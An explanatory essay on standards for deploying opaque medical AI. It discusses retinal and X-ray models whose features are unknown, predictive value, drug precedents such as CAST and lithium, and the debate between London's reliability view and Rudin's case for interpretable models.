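# Standards for deploying medical AI that works without a known mechanism

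## What it means for a medical AI to work without a known mechanism

Medical AI is software that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the eye or a written case history, and returns a diagnosis, prediction or recommendation. It is already part of routine care in some places. By 2019, Massachusetts General Hospital was running all of its roughly 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through such a system, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*.

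Many medical AI systems are opaque, meaning that no one can trace how they get from a patient's data to an output, even with full access to the code and every number in the model. Some are also very accurate, and doctors, computer scientists and ethicists disagree about whether accuracy is enough to justify using them on patients. They disagree partly because "nobody knows how it works" can mean several different things.

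### A rule that nobody writes

Early medical programs were transparent. MYCIN, from the early 1970s, was the first major attempt to imitate a doctor's reasoning in software. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs et al., 2020) recounts that programmers of that period wrote experts' knowledge as if-then statements, and the program could show the steps behind its conclusion. The approach failed on problems of any real complexity.

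Machine learning fits a model to examples instead of using rules written by experts. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a Google project did this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The model applies a long sequence of mathematical operations to a photograph's pixel values. These operations contain about 22 million adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so the output is useless at first. For each photograph in turn, the computer compares the model's output with the recorded answer, or label, such as the patient's sex or age, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The team trained the model on images from 284,335 patients and stopped when performance on a separate set of photographs no longer improved.

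The trained model is a list of 22 million numbers, called weights, used to make good predictions from new photographs. People chose the images, the labels, the general design of the calculation and when to stop training, but they did not choose which features of the images the model should use. Anyone on the team could print out the weights, but reading them would not explain how the model makes its predictions.

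### The computation, the feature and the cause

Three things may be unknown about a model like this. The first is the model mechanism, which is how the weights turn this photograph into that output. The second is the feature, which is whatever in the patient or the picture the output depends on. The third is the disease mechanism, which is why that feature goes with the disease, and is a fact about the body, not the software.

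It is possible to know which feature a model responds to, and why that feature is linked to disease, without knowing how the model computes it. A cardiologist might know that a model's output rises with the size of the heart on an X-ray, and know why failing hearts enlarge, but have no idea how the model's millions of weights measure heart size. That gap is fairly easy to accept. It is harder to accept when nobody can identify the feature, because then nobody can investigate its cause either.

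The retinal photographs are a good test case. Poplin and colleagues found that their model could tell a patient's sex from them with an AUC of 0.97. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the chance that the model gives a higher score for "female" to a randomly chosen woman's photograph than to a randomly chosen man's. Guessing would give 0.5. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) repeated the finding in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with an AUC of 0.93, using an off-the-shelf Google service and images partly from the same source. They stress that the task has no clinical use. It is interesting because retina specialists cannot do it.

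The models appear to use most of the landmarks in the retina to predict sex. Poplin's team made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to the output, and for sex these mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Korot's maps highlighted the optic nerve and the large blood vessels. Korot's model was right in 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the centre of sharp vision, but in only 69.4% of eyes with disease there, which suggests that the fovea matters too.

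*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* later reported five verified differences between the sexes, among them longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the disc in male eyes. The 26 ophthalmologists in that study at first did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart, but improved sharply after learning what to look for. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) describe a formula that uses 42 hand-measured features to identify sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. They mistakenly compare this with "97% accuracy" for deep learning, but Poplin's 0.97 is an AUC. Korot's model is the fairer comparison, with an accuracy of 86.5%, though on a different population.

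These findings don't establish which features the original models use. A feature can differ between men and women without being the one that a given model uses, and Yamashita's team still calls the features behind the AI predictions elusive. The features are therefore only partly known, and how the models compute sex from a retinal image is unknown. The team suggests that sex hormones cause the retinal differences, partly because the formula works better in children who have reached puberty, but says this is hypothetical.

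In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which the team treats as a social category, not a biological one. On X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that race cannot be identified from an X-ray.

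The team then tried to explain the result away:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95.
- Models that saw images from only one hospital, or only one make of equipment, still worked.
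- Removing any one-ninth of the picture made almost no difference.

The strangest result came from a filter that removes large shapes and leaves only fine texture. The model kept performing well after the images had lost any recognisable anatomy. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) report in their preprint, *Reading Race*, that the radiologists on the team could no longer be sure they were looking at an X-ray. After all its tests, the team could not name any image feature that explained the model's performance.

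The preprint also describes a test on a model trained to detect disease without race labels. The researchers replaced the model's last layer and trained only that layer to predict race, keeping the other weights frozen. The modified model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that an ordinary diagnostic model can contain information about race, but not that its diagnoses depend on that information.

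Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival answer in *RadDiff*. They built a system that proposes, in words, how two large sets of X-rays differ, and they conclude from it that models separate racial groups by how staff took the images and not by anatomy. This conclusion seems best treated as a lead that needs further testing.

 

The RadDiff conclusion needs further testing, because the system's top-ranked description was right for only 47% of the pairs in its own test set, and Gichoya's single-hospital results are evidence against it. The feature behind the race predictions remains unknown.

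Sometimes researchers find the feature a model uses, and it has little to do with the body. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to increase or decrease one attribute in a patient's photograph, then observed how the model's prediction changed. For a model that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye, eye makeup was one of the attributes that changed the prediction. Their method does not establish causes, so it does not explain why makeup is associated with low haemoglobin.

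Language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate matters because they can produce reasons along with their answers. They generate text piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. Suppose a model's output is a diagnosis of a clot in the lung, with the patient's long flight given as the reason. Long immobility does promote clots, but the stated reason comes from the same opaque process as the diagnosis and is not a record of that process. The diagnosis may have depended on something else in the case notes. If it stays the same when the flight is deleted and the case is run again, the flight was not needed for it. Reasons generated before the answer can influence it, but they may still omit what mattered most.

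### Secrecy, interpretable models and explanations after the fact

Opacity is easy to confuse with trade secrecy. Quinn and colleagues distinguish intrinsic opacity, which comes from the model itself, from extrinsic opacity, which arises when a company keeps its algorithm secret. Publishing the algorithm removes only the extrinsic kind. A company could also keep a ten-line risk score secret, even though anyone who saw it would quickly understand it.

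An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it produces each output. Yamashita's formula comes close, since it multiplies each of 42 measurements by a weight and adds up the results, which someone with a calculator could check. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied afterwards to account for an opaque model's output, and it may not match the model's real computation. Poplin's heat maps, for example, came from separate, smaller networks, not from the model that achieved the published accuracy. Lang and colleagues also point out that heat maps show where the important pixels are but not what matters about them, such as texture, shape or size. Experiments are needed to determine whether such explanations make a system safer.

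### How often a positive result is true

If nobody can inspect the rule, people have to judge the AI mostly by its record of right and wrong answers, and describing that record takes more than one number. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know.

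Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Take a model with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and use it on 10,000 patients in two clinics:

| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,400 | 500 |
| True positives (87% of them) | 2,088 | 435 |
| Patients without the disease | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| False positives (9% of them) | 684 | 855 |
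| All positive results | 2,772 | 1,290 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 34% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the first clinic three positives in four are true, and in the second about two in three are false alarms. With *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

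The table also rests on the optimistic assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model is used on a different population. They often don't. When Korot and colleagues took their sex classifier from UK Biobank volunteers to patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 83.9% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.2%.

Both figures also depend on the cut-off someone chooses, which is how high the model's score must be to count as positive. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrest, told Undark that missed cases are the really big problem there, but that doctors may ignore a system with too many false alarms.

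### What "benchmark" can mean

"The model beat the benchmark" can mean three different things. A benchmark can be a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, like the 57 pairs of X-ray sets on which Shen's team scored RadDiff. It can also be a level that a system has to reach, such as the AUC of about 0.8 that Lang's team required before it would study a classifier. Or it can be whatever the system is compared with, such as a radiologist or an older method. Poplin's team predicted heart attacks and similar events from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.70, and compared this with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator.

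The terms are clearer if "benchmark" means only the test set, "performance bar" means the required level of performance, and "comparator" means the alternative the model is compared with. A model can get the highest score on a benchmark and still fall short of a sensible performance bar, or meet the bar and still do worse than the doctors it would replace.

### The question and the main answers

One view is that an opaque model may be used on patients if it has proved reliable, meaning that it is right often enough on the patients and in the setting for which it is meant. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, told Undark that doctors already rely on machines they do not understand, such as MRI scanners. The cardiologist Eric Topol saw every reason to use models that succeed in prospective trials, which test a system on new patients as they arrive. Quinn and colleagues argue that medicine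 should insist on transparency because opaque models make errors hard to find, fail to earn trust and leave doctor and patient with no reasoning to discuss. Others would use the most accurate system available and then probe its behaviour. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, raised problems for all these views. He told Undark that many explanations show no real link between input and output, and that the historical data behind accuracy figures seldom represent any real-world process.

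## Treatments medicine accepted before anyone knew how they worked

Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how the drugs act on the body. They did so because they could see patients getting better. Defenders of opaque medical AI often cite this history.

### Ether, aspirin and lithium

In 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital before a surgeon cut into the man's neck. The patient felt little, and within months surgeons in Europe were using ether. Nobody knew how it acted on the brain. Pharmacologists have since found that many anaesthetics strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less active, but they still disagree about how this produces unconsciousness.

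Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, when almost the only theoretical reason to expect it to work was its chemical similarity to willow-bark remedies that doctors already gave for pain and fever. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which increase pain and inflammation. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade was looking for a poison in the urine of manic patients when he noticed that lithium made guinea pigs docile. His search for the poison failed, but in the late 1940s he tried lithium on ten manic patients. Researchers now know several enzymes in nerve cells that lithium blocks, but not which of them, if any, explains its effect on mood.

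*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) gives deep brain stimulation as another example. Implanted electrodes calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but researchers at the time could not determine why.

The list includes only treatments that worked, so it makes accepting treatments without a known mechanism look a little better than it was. Ether also had an effect that anyone in the room could see within minutes. Most treatments help only some patients, modestly and over months, so it takes a controlled comparison to tell whether they work.

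### What drug law requires

United States law has required that comparison since 1962. A company must show that its drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally taken this to mean at least two well-conducted randomised trials, according to Sung and Holman's *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation* (2023). The company does not have to show how the drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug whose action is still unclear.

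Regulators still approve a small share of drugs whose mechanism is unclear. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, sorted every new drug approved between 2013 and 2023 by its mechanism. They classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs, or 8%, and for 12 of the 424 approved through the European Medicines Agency (EMA), or 3%. Lau and Seifert think the FDA tolerates more uncertainty than the EMA, but the comparison is rough because the European count leaves out drugs that individual countries approved themselves.

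### Plausible mechanisms that led doctors astray

Knowing a mechanism, or believing that one knows it, can also be dangerous. After a heart attack, many people have ventricular extra beats, in which a pumping chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. These beats can lead to chaotic electrical activity in the heart and sudden death. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed the drugs widely, expecting to save lives. The FDA approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

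The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that expectation from 1987. The investigators first tried the drugs on heart attack survivors and kept the patients whose extra beats went away. They then assigned these patients at random to take a drug or a placebo. They stopped the flecainide and encainide part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average:

| Deaths from | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
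|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Journal Watch (1991) also reports the totals. The drugs had stopped these patients' extra heartbeats, as doctors wanted, but the patients died at more than twice the rate of the placebo group. The investigators could not explain why. Sung and Holman estimate that such drugs killed at least tens of thousands of people in ordinary practice, though this can only be a rough extrapolation.

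Philosophers still disagree about what went wrong. Howick takes CAST to show that reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, answer that nobody had examined the mechanism properly, since there was little reason to think that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The philosopher Bennett Holman blames the drug industry. According to his account, as retold in Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021), companies supported the cardiologist who ran a conference on what the FDA should accept as proof. The cardiologist prevented a proper discussion of critics' objections to the theory, and the FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as sufficient proof, although some of its own staff doubted that it was. Sung and Holman remark that everyone finds support for their own view in the case.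 On all these accounts, doctors learned how the drugs affected survival only because the trial counted deaths.

Breast cancer treatment twice went wrong in a similar way. For decades surgeons removed the whole breast along with the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that women who had smaller operations lived just as long. Later, oncologists reasoned that much higher doses of chemotherapy should kill many more cancer cells. Such doses also destroy bone marrow, so they stored some of each patient's marrow beforehand and returned it afterwards. Women with advanced disease went through this gruelling treatment before randomised trials found that it did not help them live longer.

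Patient data are not always more reliable than a theory, and hormone replacement therapy was supported by both. Estrogen appeared to protect the heart through its effects on blood fats, blood vessels and clotting, and one study that followed about 6,000 women for ten years or more found lower death rates among those who took hormones. A randomised trial then found more deaths from heart disease, stroke and breast cancer among women given hormones. Howick notes that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. This should have raised doubts earlier, because hormones could not explain that difference and the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers still think that hormones protect the heart in women under 60.

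### Was Semmelweis ignored for want of a theory?

The case of Ignaz Semmelweis is the usual example of the opposite mistake, where doctors reject a good result because they cannot explain it. In the 1840s Vienna's general hospital had two maternity clinics and assigned women to them largely by day of the week. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, staffed the First Clinic. Midwives staffed the Second, where far fewer mothers died of childbed fever. In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after being cut during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that matter from corpses caused the fever, and had the staff of the First Clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

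*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) calculates that 7.8% of mothers died in the five months before handwashing began and 3.0% in the seven months after. In 1848 the rate was 1.3%, about the same as in the midwives' clinic.

Many of Semmelweis's colleagues were unconvinced, partly for theoretical reasons. The obstetrician Charles Meigs asked why a contagion would strike only women who were pregnant or had just given birth, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. Professor Levy of Copenhagen thought the specks under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone. He also suspected that the fall in deaths was chance, and the figures he had gave him some grounds for this. The first report covered only 1847, including an autumn in which deaths rose again after staff carried infection from a patient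 with a tumour to other women. A probable misprint also made the death rate before handwashing look like 5.6%. The much better results for 1848 were not published until 1861.

Semmelweis had a theory of why handwashing worked, and it may have hurt his case. Lynøe and colleagues note that many clinicians adopted handwashing while rejecting his explanation, and speculate that doctors might have accepted it more readily as a "black box procedure" with no hypothesis attached. The lack of an accepted theory was one of several obstacles. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) disputes the familiar story that his contemporaries dismissed his results and that deaths returned to their old level after he left.

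### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007, the philosophers of science Federica Russo and Jon Williamson used Semmelweis to support what is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. It holds that to establish that a treatment causes an outcome, scientists need evidence both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism links them. Correlation alone can mislead. For example, places with more storks may have more births. Parkkinen and colleagues add that the mechanism must be able to account for the size of the correlation, so it has to operate in enough of the patients.

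The thesis could mean that scientists must know what the mechanism is, or only that they must have grounds to believe one exists. Williamson told Howick that he meant the second, and that a randomised trial could supply those grounds. Lithium easily meets that standard. Howick replies that the thesis then requires nothing beyond the trial, because a trial good enough to show that the treatment makes a difference already gives grounds to believe that a mechanism exists.

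The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Parkkinen and colleagues concede that clinical studies are sometimes enough on their own. They want several large, well-run, independent studies that consistently show a big enough effect, and they think such evidence is rare.

Howick still accepts mechanistic reasoning if it meets two requirements. He defines it as a chain of inference from a treatment to an outcome that patients care about, such as living longer. These inferences often fail because the body is complicated and researchers miss a link, or because a link behaves unexpectedly under treatment. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. His first requirement is that researchers have identified the mechanisms all the way from treatment to outcome and established how they behave under treatment. His second is that researchers allow for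 these mechanisms being complex and working only with some probability.

Howick's example of a chain of reasoning that passes is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Good studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a wider windpipe makes breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients breathed better, and Howick wonders whether the trial was ethical. The case is convincing but unusually simple, and clinical studies had already established the difficult links.

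### What a mechanism is good for

Trials show what happened to the patients in them, and knowing a treatment's mechanism helps doctors decide whether the results apply to other patients. CAST enrolled people who had survived heart attacks, but guidelines went on to warn against flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went well beyond the evidence. Whether that is right depends on why the drug killed people. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that cardiologists now attribute the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply. If they are right, a patient with neither may face much less risk, though someone would still have to check.

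Knowing a mechanism can also help doctors identify the patients a drug will harm. Abacavir, an HIV drug licensed in 1998, caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of users, and at first doctors could not tell who was at risk. Similar reactions to other drugs involved certain immune-system genes, so researchers examined those genes and found the variant responsible. Doctors now test for it before prescribing abacavir, and the reaction has become much less common.

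Doctors can understand a drug's risks without knowing how it works, because its safe dose and its interactions often depend on different mechanisms from its benefit. They don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they do know that the kidneys remove it from the blood and that too much is poisonous. So they measure its level, lower the dose when the kidneys are weak, and watch for common painkillers and blood-pressure pills that make the body retain it.

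### Comparing a model with a drug

Medicine regularly uses drugs it cannot explain, so opaque AI cannot be rejected on the grounds that medicine never acts without an explanation. CAST also suggests that requiring a plausible mechanism first may not protect patients. But modern medicine accepts an unexplained drug after controlled trials have shown that it helps patients, so these precedents give little support for deploying a model that has only scored well on stored cases.

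The comparison also mixes up two kinds of ignorance. With lithium, the disease mechanism is unknown, while with an opaque model, the model mechanism is unknown, and often the feature is too. A diagnostic model resembles a blood test more than a pill because it does not act on the body. Saying that an X-ray probably shows pneumonia does not imply that the X-ray causes anything, so the Russo-Williamson thesis does not directly apply. But the claim that patients will do better if a hospital uses the model is causal, and it needs the same sort of evidence as a claim about a drug.

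A drug also stays the same over time, as lithium has since Cade used it, but a software company can change its model overnight. A trial of the old version may then provide little evidence about the new one. The company can avoid this problem by freezing the model and testing each new version before releasing it.

Even after a model is frozen, its performance can change with the make of the scanner, the way a clinic writes its notes, and the mix of patients. A drug's effects also vary between patients, as the abacavir reaction shows, but they don't depend on scanners or notes. The retinal sex classifier performed worse at a new hospital, while the X-ray race models maintained their performance. Nobody could have predicted from the models' weights which would work well elsewhere.

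A model also differs from a drug in that it gives each patient a different answer, while everyone in the treated group of a simple drug trial gets the same drug. A model can therefore do very well on average and still be usually wrong for one group of patients. Averages hide such groups in drug trials too, but a bad reaction to a drug is often noticeable, while a patient whose cancer the model has missed goes home reassured.

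Models are easier to study than drugs in one respect. Researchers can run a model on a hundred thousand old cases without putting anyone at risk, or change a single detail in a patient's record and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can give the same patient a drug a thousand times under slightly different conditions. If hospitals and companies run these experiments, they can learn part of how a model works.

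Hospitals that use opaque AI models need repeat testing more than doctors who prescribe drugs do. When a patient on lithium develops kidney trouble, the doctor already knows that the dose may have to come down. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines doesn't know how the change will affect an opaque model, so it has to test the model again to find out whether it still works.

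## The argument that proven reliability is enough

If nobody can tell from an opaque model's weights how it will perform at a new hospital, the only way to find out is to test it. Some philosophers think nobody should require more than good enough test results. Alex John London, who directs the Center for Ethics and Policy at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 papers, which reach no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. London appears repeatedly in those papers as the leading figure among those who think it need not be.

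### London's argument

London's argument has four premises:

1. Doctors know only part of how diseases and treatments work. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers understand the forces on a bridge almost completely. Medicine is not like that. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had some theory behind it.
2. The results of careful tests often have a firmer footing than the theories that are supposed to explain them. Aspirin and lithium worked for decades without a good theory. High doses of beta-carotene had a theory in their favour, and in a large trial the people who took them got more lung cancer.
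3. Doctors' own judgment is opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age, sex and other illnesses often goes beyond what any trial has shown, and may not be able to say what tipped the decision.
4. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand harms patients. Some go undiagnosed and others have tests they did not need.

London concludes that a general rule requiring medical AI to be explainable would do damage. His critics Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his verdict that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". This verdict applies only to a blanket preference, because London allows for a less accurate model if there is concrete assurance that its other benefits make up for the loss.

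London also thinks readable models carry a risk of their own. One model for predicting which patients would return to hospital treated a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. People who see a rule like that may take it for a causal one and act on it, even though researchers have tested only whether it helps to predict.

The conditions he attaches are demanding:

- Hospitals should use a system only for the tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.
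- Developers should test it on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the point at which its accuracy breaks down.
- Before routine use, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.
- Hospitals should go on auditing it as medical practice changes.

A year earlier, London had also argued in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the testing should be independent and that regulators such as the FDA should enforce it. A model that had only an excellent score on stored cases would not meet his standard.

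### Computational reliabilism

London says what should happen before a hospital uses a model, while Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when a doctor has good reason to believe the model's output. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight in good light without knowing optics. In the same way, an oncologist can trust a program's chemotherapy dose if the program is reliable, even if she cannot follow the calculation.

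They call this computational reliabilism. In its formal version, the next set of results from a reliable system is more likely to be trustworthy than the next set from an unreliable system that got its first results right by luck. So a run of correct answers counts only as evidence about the process behind it, and other evidence is needed to rule out luck. They name four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares a program's results with solutions that are already known, and validation compares them with experimental data.
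- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on the model's core features or is an artefact, for example of a bad simplification.
- A history of successful and failed implementations. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers had failed to test the software thoroughly. Programmers changed their practices after failures of this kind.
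- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of specialists who assess the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, partly because reliability differs between institutions. They note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

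In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply to critics who took the four sources for a fixed checklist. They say that others can be added, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that trust comes in degrees. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to use. If a model validates well but the specialists dislike it, a hospital cannot determine from the theory which should count for more. Durán has since regrouped the sources under technical performance, fit with scientific practice, and acceptance by the relevant communities. He admits that he still has no full answer on how to weigh them.

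Durán argues that accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a model on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the model had found some real pattern in the photographs. But criminality depends on laws and courts, and nothing in criminology supports inferring it from a face. On Durán's account, the model was therefore unreliable despite its high AUC.

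The theory is weaker on transparency. Durán and Jongsma say the theory does not require transparency, but later they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Their main argument against depending on transparency is a regress. Suppose a second program draws a heat map to show how a skin cancer model works. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque as the model. This is a good argument against post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma say little about interpretable models beyond wondering whether they would defeat the purpose of having AI.

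They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately in case an infection develops, while another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the model, but its reliability doesn't determine which of them is right.

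### Can a doctor appraise an unexplained result?

Some critics deny that the gaps in medical theory justify trusting a treatment or tool because it tests well. They say evidence-based medicine requires doctors to appraise evidence critically, and nobody can appraise an output that comes without reasons. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* answers that doctors can appraise how developers built and tested the model, as they would appraise a drug trial. For instance, they can check whether the training data included patients like theirs. This seems right, as long as the developer publishes the information.

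Hatherley and colleagues accept that the drug precedents count against banning opaque models altogether, but they point out that the precedents do not show opaque models to be as good a choice as readable ones. A doctor choosing between two equally effective drugs could sensibly prefer the one she understands.

### A double standard for machines?

London's claim that doctors are opaque too has led to a dispute. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli's group as observing that people are often wrong about why they decided something and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. A radiologist who says that a shadow "looked wrong" has not described what her brain did with the image. Doctors also diagnose idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and reach some diagnoses only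 by ruling out everything else. Patients accept both kinds of diagnosis without a full explanation.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that in some situations, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do.

In medicine, there is some reason to hold a model to a stricter standard than a doctor. A radiologist with a blind spot harms her own patients, and a colleague with different habits may catch the mistake. A model used in 200 hospitals has the same blind spot in all of them, and running it again on the same image gives no second opinion. People also have a fair idea of how other people fail, but nobody has comparable experience with a new model. A radiologist who reads X-rays well in one hospital will probably read them well in the next, and she can say when she is tired or the image is blurred.

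Models are much easier to test than doctors. Few hospitals could say what share of cancers each of their radiologists misses. The risk that a model will repeat the same error across many patients is a good reason to test models harder than doctors, but it is a reason to demand explanations only if they would help someone find the errors.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The claim that simpler models lead to more deaths depends on those models being less accurate. For example, if 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, an opaque model with 92% sensitivity finds 460 of them and misses 40. A readable model with 88% sensitivity finds 440 and misses 60. If both raise the same number of false alarms, choosing the readable one leaves 20 more sick people undiagnosed.

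In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data, such as tables of ages, diagnoses and test results. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed set of data, the algorithms performed within 1% of one another. The big gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, which helped them find and correct mistakes in the data. Their most accurate final models were simple ones.

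Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a secret program that American judges use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes do equally well. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A hospital model that depends on a long form would have the same problem.

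In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin offers a theory of why simple models so often perform as well as complex ones. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that patients with identical records fare differently. No model can predict noise, so when there is a lot of it, many different models perform about equally well. If that group is large enough, it will probably include a simple model, as long as simple formulas can approximate the complicated ones reasonably well. She adds that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Whether a clear X-ray shows a broken wrist is a much less noisy question than whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, so her theory gives less reason to expect a simple model to match an opaque one at reading the X-ray.

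*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) nevertheless extends the claim to images, and finds no reason to think an interpretable robotic surgeon would be worse than an opaque one. That is a lot to infer from benchmark results. None of this evidence covers language models that read a whole case history. The if-then programs of the 1970s were readable, but they failed on problems of that complexity.

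Readable models sometimes predict less accurately than opaque ones, even on hospital records. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compared a readable and an opaque model for predicting which patients would fall. The readable model substantially outperformed the scoring tool already in use, and the opaque model did better still. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends readable models as the first choice for high-stakes decisions, but warns that the classical ones oversimplify when many factors interact.

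There is also a mathematical reply to Rudin. Let *F* be all the models that could do a task, *I* the interpretable ones among them, and *A*(*m*) the accuracy of model *m*. Since *I* is part of *F*:

best *A*(*m*) in *I* ≤ best *A*(*m*) in *F*

As *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out, requiring interpretability can therefore never raise the best accuracy available. This is true, but it doesn't show that the requirement lowers accuracy. The best interpretable model may be as accurate as the best model of any kind, which is roughly what Rudin claims for many tasks. The argument also concerns the best model that could exist, while developers choose among those they can find with limited and faulty data, and being able to read a model may help them find a better one.

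Some of London's own evidence fits Rudin's position well. London cites decades of research by Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and others, in which simple algorithms often beat clinicians at specific predictions and the clinicians overrated their own abilities. This research is a reason to prefer a formula to a doctor's hunch, but it gives no reason to prefer an opaque formula to a readable one.

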